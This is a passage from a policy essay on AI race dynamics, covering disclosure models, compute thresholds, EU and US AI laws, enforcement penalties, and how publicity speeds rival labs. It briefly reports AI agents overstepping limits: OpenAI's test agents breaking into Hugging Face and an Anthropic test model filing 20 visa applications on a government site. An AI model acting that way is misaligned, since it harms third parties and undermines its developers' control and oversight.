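When two teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, which makes the race safer. If the teams are close, the same knowledge makes the race much more dangerous, and on average this harm outweighs the benefit.

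Armstrong and colleagues point out that this holds only for some values. With µ and e both at 0.5, the risks are 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know their own strength and 67% when they know everything, so when teams already know their own strength, also learning their rival's lowers the risk. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, and µ and e back at 2 and 1, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. Ignorance lowers the risk only slightly in this case because there are too many competitors for any team to be careful.

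### What luck does to the result

In this model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. (Robert Trager has since joined the Index's panel of experts.) Their rivals are two states, and the state with the lower score can still win by luck. How often it does so depends on what they call decisiveness, m. A state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

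1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

When luck plays a large part, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Knowledge of both capabilities then does more good than harm, because it reassures distant rivals. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, it is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In both models, knowing nothing is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but this is little use as advice because real laboratories have a fair idea of their own abilities.

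They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate public count might have prevented much of that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and it sped up their satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism believable but don't test it, because the scholars chose them to fit the model. The missile case also involves a false belief, which is worse than simple ignorance.

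Later models complicate the advice further. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a wider gap between leader and laggard makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. A laggard with no other way to catch up may use a risky technology. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The bargain depends on the size of the gap, so the parties need at least a rough idea of each other's capabilities.

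Nobody has measured how much a small lead in the AI race matters. The lead has changed hands often, which suggests that a small advantage today does not matter much. If so, public knowledge of capabilities may do little harm. But if AI systems take over the research, a company that is slightly ahead could use its better model to pull further ahead. Public knowledge of capabilities would then be more dangerous, and demand for it would also be highest.

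### Which facts to track

Publishing companies' safety practices is less risky than publishing their capabilities, because a report that a company has outside evaluators, or that it tested a model before release, doesn't reveal that its rival is two months behind. Publishing safety practices also helps companies make bargains. In the two-team example, a team that does not yet know who is ahead expects a payoff of 0.5 if both promise full safety, but only about 0.29 if they race with full knowledge. Both should want the promise, as long as each can check that the other is keeping it. Once the weaker team learns its position, it gains nothing by promising. This is a reason to agree on safety rules early and to track whether companies follow them.

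Reporting on laboratories' safety can also do some harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state cuts back on safety when its rival cares less about disasters, so a report that one laboratory is reckless may frighten others into cutting back too. But without such reports, the reckless laboratory faces no consequences, and its rivals may suspect the worst anyway.

Facts about how careful a company is are sometimes hard to separate from facts about what its models can do, because a report on a test for dangerous abilities usually includes the score. A tracker can publish who ran the test, whether it took place before release and what the company did about the result. Withholding scores for models already on sale achieves little, since any rival can buy access and test them. The sensitive facts are how well unreleased models and methods work and how soon the next model will be ready. A tracker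 that learns these facts should pass them to officials who can act on them, and tell the public only whether the company was careful.

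## Government monitoring of AI research

Officials can demand information that companies would not give a public tracker, keep it confidential, and punish companies that lie. They can monitor the computing power developers use, company conduct, or the research itself. By December 2026, several governments had rules about computing power and company conduct, but hardly any law applied directly to research.

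### Watching from outside

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early and much more modest proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Governments would set up permanent teams to measure AI repeatedly, so that officials would notice changes. The teams would count research papers by subject and country, follow scores on standard tests, and estimate from published papers how much computing power each result had needed. They would also test products on sale, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had done in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

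The main benefit of monitoring would be early warning. If research on using AI to attack computers began to grow much faster than research on defending them, a government could put more money into defence. Officials would see about as much of companies' work as an ordinary customer could, since Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for privileged access to internal work.

That restraint made the scheme cheap and hard to object to, but it also made the scheme rely on companies publishing their work, and the leading companies now publish less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so no customer could have examined them. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without better monitoring, AI would surprise policymakers, who would then legislate in a hurry. The events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well, though the scheme they proposed would probably not have prevented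 the surprise.

### Computing power

Training a large model takes a number of arithmetic operations that a developer can estimate in advance. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model learns from. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

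A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a developer has legal duties. Only an organisation with a large data centre can do that much computing in a reasonable time, so officials can identify the frontier companies without having to judge how capable a model is.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations used in training. A company that crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In October 2023 President Biden set an American threshold of 10²⁶ by executive order. Developers above it had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests, so the department could learn of a training run before it finished. President Trump revoked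 the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as Biden's now-revoked executive order, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The developer of the hypothetical model above would have duties in Europe but not under the Californian law.

Crossing a threshold obliges a company to report, not to stop, and companies calculate for themselves whether they have crossed it. In November 2026, several European campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what companies declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

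Officials could check such claims against records of who owns advanced chips and where they are, but those records are poor. The US Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports to China, spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected smuggling. It added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. These controls are meant to keep chips out of China, but a government that wanted to audit training runs would need much the same information.

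### Company conduct

| Rule | What companies report | Who receives it | Who checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Training above the threshold, risk assessments, serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can test models | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
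| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, critical incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's emergency services office | The attorney general, who can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the state's financial regulator | The new office; the attorney general, who can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
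| White House task force's demand | "Rogue" behaviour by AI systems, and its remedy | The task force | Nobody named | No stated sanction |

The EU has the strongest powers in this table. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A law passed that summer postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models still took effect on schedule (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*).

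According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The campaign groups want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

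California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The most serious incident yet, the Hugging Face break-in, happened within seven months, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls the veto a mistake. Newsom has since signed two more bills on AI safeguards, and New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws.

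The federal government has mostly tried to weaken such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order can't repeal state laws, but it can discourage legislators from passing or keeping them. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican's bill with a 10²⁶ threshold failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

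Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026. The Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it as a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord that commits them to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary. Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that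 the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

The task force told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour after an Anthropic test model filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website. It called this a duty, not a voluntary step. But it did not say how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Clayton has said the task force is considering mandatory reporting.

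### Investigations after the break-ins

Officials did not need an AI-specific law to investigate the break-ins. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing material, and it plans to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can use marketing material to enforce safety promises because it can act against companies that mislead their customers, but it has much less basis for acting against a reckless company that promises nothing.

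Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before news of the subpoenas broke. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his case rests on public nuisance and unfair business practices, areas of law much older than SB 53.

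Bonta's suit is the official action closest to capability research, because it concerns what OpenAI did in its own test environment before releasing anything. If he wins, every AI lab in California will have reason to examine its experiments as carefully as its products. He has not yet proved his claims, and OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the same break-in in September. His party lost its Senate majority in November, so Democrats will control the committees and their subpoenas from January. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have said they plan to oversee how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A Senate committee can't fine anyone, but it can make executives answer questions under oath, which may produce evidence for the FTC, the states or a new law.

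### What a penalty deters

A company that treats the law purely as a cost will compare what it gains from a shortcut, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance, p, of having to pay it. The law deters the shortcut only if

p × F > G.

A hypothetical company with an annual worldwide turnover of $40 billion is considering skipping a required safety evaluation to release a model a week early. The largest EU fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the Commission imposes it, the expected fine is $0.24 billion, which is less than the company's weekly turnover of $0.77 billion.

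The company will gain less than a week's turnover from the early release, because most customers would have paid for the old model anyway and turnover isn't profit. But the shortcut is still profitable if it is worth more than 31% of a week's turnover. Hiring more inspectors helps only up to a point, because even a certain fine equals just 11 days' turnover and can't deter a shortcut worth two weeks' turnover. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of turnover.

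Now suppose that officials can instead stop the company from selling its models anywhere for eight weeks. The company would lose $6.2 billion in turnover, so a 20% chance of a sales ban has an expected cost of $1.2 billion, five times the expected fine. If the shortcut is worth a full week's turnover, the threat of a fine deters the company only when the chance of punishment is above 64%, compared with 12.5% for the threat of a ban.

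A stop also takes away the time a company gained by skipping an evaluation. If the company only pays a fine, it keeps its week's lead over its rivals, but if it has to stop for eight weeks, it ends up seven weeks worse off than if it had done the evaluation. An order to stop training might cost little revenue at first, but it would similarly delay every later model. Companies that fear losing researchers and investors to a rival would probably dread that delay more than a fine.

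No authority has quite this power yet. The EU can exclude a model only from its own market. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the invented company's turnover, an eight-week exclusion costs the company $1.2 billion, the same as the fine. Exclusion has little effect on a model that the company uses only in its American laboratories. Bonta's lawsuit could prove stronger than SB 53 here, since a court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it. Representative Ted Lieu has introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, and Newsom has ordered research into such a switch.

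Officials may also hesitate to use such a drastic power. If they imposed a fine in one case out of five but a stop in only one out of fifty, the expected cost of a stop would fall to $0.12 billion, half that of the fine. A law could reduce this problem with short stops that begin automatically, for instance when a company misses a deadline for a safety report.

### What regulators don't know

The chance of punishment depends on what officials can find out, and they know far less than the companies' staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff between them. An engineer knows whether colleagues tested a model thoroughly or stopped after an afternoon, but an official who reads the resulting report may have no way to tell.

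Regulators in other fields cope with similar gaps in knowledge. Tax inspectors know less about a business than its owner does, so they rely on random audits, heavy penalties for lying and tips from insiders. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. One such employee can tell 36 officials where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could narrow the gap further.

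Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves, partly to build up their own skilled staff. This is harder now that companies pay so much for the same skills, but it is still sensible because a government without experts has to rely on the companies to explain their own reports.

### Who shapes the rules

Large companies can afford to influence the laws that bind them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, accuses OpenAI of praising regulation in public while trying to weaken or defeat plans for mandatory outside audits in states such as Massachusetts. Anthropic's draft bill raised the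 same worry about company influence, and critics attacked it as far too weak.

But the industry doesn't always get its way. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next year the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

Companies also change their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI was already facing investigation, so it may have had little to lose by asking for rules that would also bind its competitors, but the public would get a stronger law whatever its motive.

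Revenue thresholds also answer David Sacks's complaint that regulation protects giants from startups. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the failed Utah bill used the same figure, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A startup below that line has little to fear from such a law and may even benefit, since its largest competitors have to spend time on safety reports that it can skip. It is less certain that small developers will stay harmless, because better methods let them do more with less money.

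### Governments that want the technology

A government that monitors AI research may want the results for itself. Whittlestone and Clark listed the "strategic edge" a government might gain among the benefits of monitoring. Five years later, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for the American system for reporting AI incidents. Companies are to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) to him. If a company reports that an AI agent found an unknown flaw in a server and used it to break in, the military learns of a useful weapon as well as a safety problem.

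Such a government has reasons to keep the research going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "We can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Clayton calls the task force the "cop on the beat", but he also says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* that he doesn't want to hold companies back. Officials who think this way may press companies to secure their models against theft and stop their agents from attacking government websites, while encouraging them to make the models more capable.

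Intelligence and defence agencies have advantages as monitors. They employ people who understand computer security, and they are used to keeping secrets, which matters when a report describes how to do something dangerous. A possible remedy for their conflict of interest is to separate the people who inspect AI from the people who buy it. The United States did something similar with nuclear power in 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. A civilian inspectorate for AI could still pass urgent warnings to the military, but its staff's careers would not depend on how well American weapons perform.

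### The research itself

Existing laws barely cover the research that leads to new models. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would examine how a company does its research, whether or not it sells the result.

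Compute thresholds do little to help governments monitor AI research, because many important ideas need little computing power. For about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, developers needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s running for a year at a realistic speed carry out about 10²³ operations, which is a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's.

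Ideas of this kind also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that once required 10²⁶ operations would require only about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, which is below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, and the European Commission has the power to adjust the EU's. But a lower threshold covers more universities and small companies, most of which are doing nothing dangerous.

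### Restricting research by treaty

Some proposals would therefore restrict research by international agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, relied on a worldwide limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, would limit computing power and also impose legal bans on research. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which is meant to keep research from moving from one country to the other.

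The draft would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. The second category includes work on decentralised training, which spreads a training run over many sites and would make it harder for inspectors to find. A technical body with staff from the member countries could check compliance. A later paper on enforcing such bans, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, does not settle which research should be banned, but it lists chip design as a possibility.

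Inspectors can sometimes see what researchers are doing, even though they can't see researchers' ideas. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Inspectors could likewise look for AI specialists who have stopped publishing, or for a group of them who have all moved to the same obscure institute. This would work best while the research depends on a few hundred people, and much less well once AI systems do most of it.

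Even according to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Bessent's remarks suggest that it is far off, since each government would have to believe that the other had really stopped.

### The freedom to do research

Many scientists would object to such a treaty even if inspectors could enforce it, because it would forbid people from finding things out. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified and the United States has only signed, commits its members to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". American courts have also protected some technical writing as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software, and a federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case,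 and the government relaxed the rules.

Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a project will make models safer or more capable, so a vague ban on capability research would scare people away from safety research too. Officials could also use the ban against scientists they dislike for other reasons.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that freedom of research has never included the freedom to endanger other people. Universities review experiments on human subjects, and governments control who may work with the most dangerous pathogens. Most frontier AI researchers have already accepted limits from their employers. Those employers decide what they study and what they may publish, so a legal limit would take less freedom from them than from a university mathematician.

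These replies are convincing for large experiments, because a government that licenses big training runs leaves everyone free to think, write and try things out on a small scale. The objection is strongest against the treaty's research bans, which exist because small-scale work can defeat a limit on large runs. A ban on a short list of named techniques, which expires unless governments renew it, would be easier to defend than a general ban on making AI more capable. It would also miss any dangerous technique that nobody had thought to list.

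## How publicising an insight speeds up progress

A public list of forbidden techniques would also tell every developer which techniques are worth trying. Critics and trackers run a similar risk whenever they describe a company's research, and so does a company that boasts about its own. Publicity helps other developers in three ways:

- It gives them the method, so they can copy it instead of inventing it.
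- It proves that something can be done, so they know that an expensive attempt is likely to succeed.
- It draws money and talent, so more people make the attempt and have more computing power to make it with.

Suppose a company invents a training method that its rivals would need 18 months to find on their own. They would need 12 months if they knew only that such a method worked, and 4 months if they could read the paper. Suppose also that excited press coverage brings rivals enough money and staff to work one and a half times as fast.

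| What rivals have | Time needed at their usual pace | Time needed with extra money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 12 months |
| Proof that the method works | 12 months | 8 months |
| The paper | 4 months | Just under 3 months |

Proof alone shortens the company's lead by 6 months. If the proof also sets off a rush of investment, the company loses 10 months, more than half its lead, even if it publishes nothing about its method. Publishing the paper shortens the lead most, but a company that withholds the paper and announces the result at a press conference still loses much of its lead.

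Proof that an idea works is valuable because promising ideas often fail at scale, and a large trial can cost millions of dollars. A manager who would not spend that much on an untested idea may do so immediately after learning that it worked for a rival.

### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the 2013 race model, gave the problem its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He defined openness as releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical. He expected a small increase in openness to speed up AI only modestly. One developer choosing to be open would probably speed up the whole field, but requiring every developer to be open might slow research by making it less profitable.

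Bostrom worried more about a narrower gap between competitors. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. The leader then can't pause without losing its place. Bostrom imagined a developer that has otherwise finished its AI but needs six months to build and test a way of controlling it. In the example above, that developer could take the six months without losing its lead if rivals knew only that its method worked, but not if they had the paper. In a close race, the leader also can't accept a safety measure that weakens its system, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

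A crowded race is also more likely to include somebody reckless. If each close rival has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

Bostrom also saw real benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the fear of such concentrated power was justified. Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers, which matters because developers can fool themselves about safety for much longer than about whether their systems work, which they test constantly. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques and goals. He thought openness about capabilities had a mixed effect, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

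The harm from publishing an idea also depends on timing. Ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then even without publication, so a developer might publish openly at first and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that such a developer can't also use its openness as a promise to share the final rewards, since everyone knows it may stop.

His analysis contains no data, and its main conclusion depends on how much of a leader's advantage comes from its ideas. If most of it comes from chips, publishing the ideas closes only a small part of the gap.

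### How GPT-3 spread

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied a case in which ideas and chips both mattered. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which was very large for its time. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. He used public sources and consulted about 30 experts.

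DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Nobody shared the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta shared those of OPT-175B with researchers it approved. A lack of computing power held developers back the most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

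Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they lacked the insight that very large language models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. GPT-3 helped them mainly by demonstrating this.

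Publishing technical details helped imitators much less. Cottier estimated that publishing a model's full training settings saves an imitator about 8% of its computing costs. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who tried to reproduce GPT-3, saved perhaps a month by copying OpenAI's settings and lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code. The same lack of code delayed Meta by only about two weeks. OpenAI kept its training software to itself, but Nvidia released similar tools, and several imitators used them.

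Smaller groups received funding after the insight had been proven. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, gave EleutherAI free computing power because it wanted somebody to test its equipment. French research agencies put €3 million of computing time into BLOOM, another imitator.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He thought GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019, about 14 months before DeepMind's Gopher. On his central guess, the lead would have been about 20 months without that knowledge.

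Each of these numbers is unreliable on its own. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to inside information, the paper or the excitement that followed. One researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that his colleagues had already begun building larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Both are recollections, and they suggest rather different effects. Cottier also warned that his estimates often span a factor of ten and that he had studied only a handful of cases in one narrow field. His conclusion that proof mattered more than technical detail is more convincing, because it rests on what the leading companies already had.

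### Chinchilla and ChatGPT

DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model is a good example of publicity that gives away a method. It showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that a developer who followed the paper could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing power, which would have cut the cost of OpenAI's final training run from about $12 million to $4 million. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. That is plausible, since more groups can spend $4 million than $12 million, but they did not count the groups. The saving also let the richest developers build better models.

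OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but revealed hardly any of its method to competitors. Wasil and colleagues thought the release had increased excitement about AI and sped up progress. They also noted that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The investment came less than two months after the release, but Microsoft had been backing OpenAI since 2019 and might have invested anyway.

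Publicity can also promote caution. According to Wasil and colleagues, the strange behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat after its release in early 2023 made more people aware of the risks. People who read about a powerful new AI system may want to fund it, regulate it, or do both.

### How long a lead lasts now

The best current evidence on how long a lead lasts comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (29 May 2026) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The estimate used an index that combines many tests, on which the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

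Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the people who run a coding test called WeirdML, used 17 tests. For each test, they set a series of scores and recorded how much later the first open model reached each score than the first closed model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's open R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking and computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days individual open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

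| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A combined index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of individual models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

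Private test questions probably measure general ability better than public ones, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Models with equal scores can also differ in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025.

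None of these estimates measures how long an idea stays secret. A follower can catch up by copying the idea, inventing its own, buying more chips or training its model on a stronger model's answers. The count also starts at a closed model's release, when its developer may already have had it for months, as Anthropic had with its Mythos models.

Followers nevertheless seem much faster than they were in 2020. An equally good open model appeared 23 months after GPT-3, and the lag is now less than half that on every measure in the table, even though leading companies publish less than they did. The comparison is rough, because Cottier's figure is for one model and the newer estimates average over many. The shorter lag is hard to explain if published methods mattered most. It makes more sense if everybody now believes large models pay off and has the money to build them.

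Secrecy may still delay the spread of insights somewhat. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open models and the leading ones was smallest when R1 appeared and has grown since, and Epoch AI also found that it widened slightly after October 2025. Greater secrecy could be one cause, but so could the leaders' growing advantage in computing power.

A leader that needed six months for safety work, as in Bostrom's example, could stay ahead of open models for that long if the private-question estimate is right, but not if Epoch's is. Its closed rivals might be even closer behind.

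### Warnings as advertising

People who warn about AI have to say that it is powerful, which is also what its developers tell investors. A forecast that AI will soon do a month of an engineer's work is a reason for officials to regulate it and for fund managers to buy shares. A test for dangerous abilities can show the public what to fear, but engineers can also use it to check whether their latest change made the system more capable.

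There is little direct evidence that warnings speed up AI. The closest evidence comes from GPT-3, where Cottier found that attention rose steeply only after users began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid excitement and discussed the model's weaknesses in it. If warnings work similarly, a tester's video of an AI agent breaking into a server will draw far more attention to the agent than a table of scores would. But the GPT-3 demonstrations came from enthusiastic customers, and alarmed critics may attract a different audience.

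The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran in 2010. But Altman may have been teasing a critic, and DeepMind's founders might have found other investors without the conference.

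More recently, Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars on the stock market two months after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post. This shows only that warnings don't always scare investors away, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have raised more or less without the post.

How much a warning speeds up rivals also depends on whether and how soon the result would have come out anyway. In the earlier example, rivals need 18 months unaided and 12 with proof. If the company plans to announce its result in three months, the rivals will do a sixth of the work before then, assuming none of their effort is wasted. After the announcement they need five-sixths of 12 months, or 10 more, so they finish in month 13. If a critic reveals the result today, they finish in month 12. The critic has sped them up by one month, compared with six if the company had meant to keep the result secret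 for good. Critics who write about products already on sale therefore speed rivals up very little, since anyone can try the product.

Rivals learn almost nothing about what to build from a general warning that AI agents are becoming dangerous, but they learn where to look if someone warns that a particular design has caused a sudden jump in ability. This was the difficulty with reporting on the design of OpenAI's Astra in autumn 2026.

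### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation whose testing team later became METR, believes that publishing what models can do lowers the risk on balance. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he wanted testers to share their tasks, results and descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses. He would also let them reveal small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He was writing mainly about agents, language models that carry out a task step by step.

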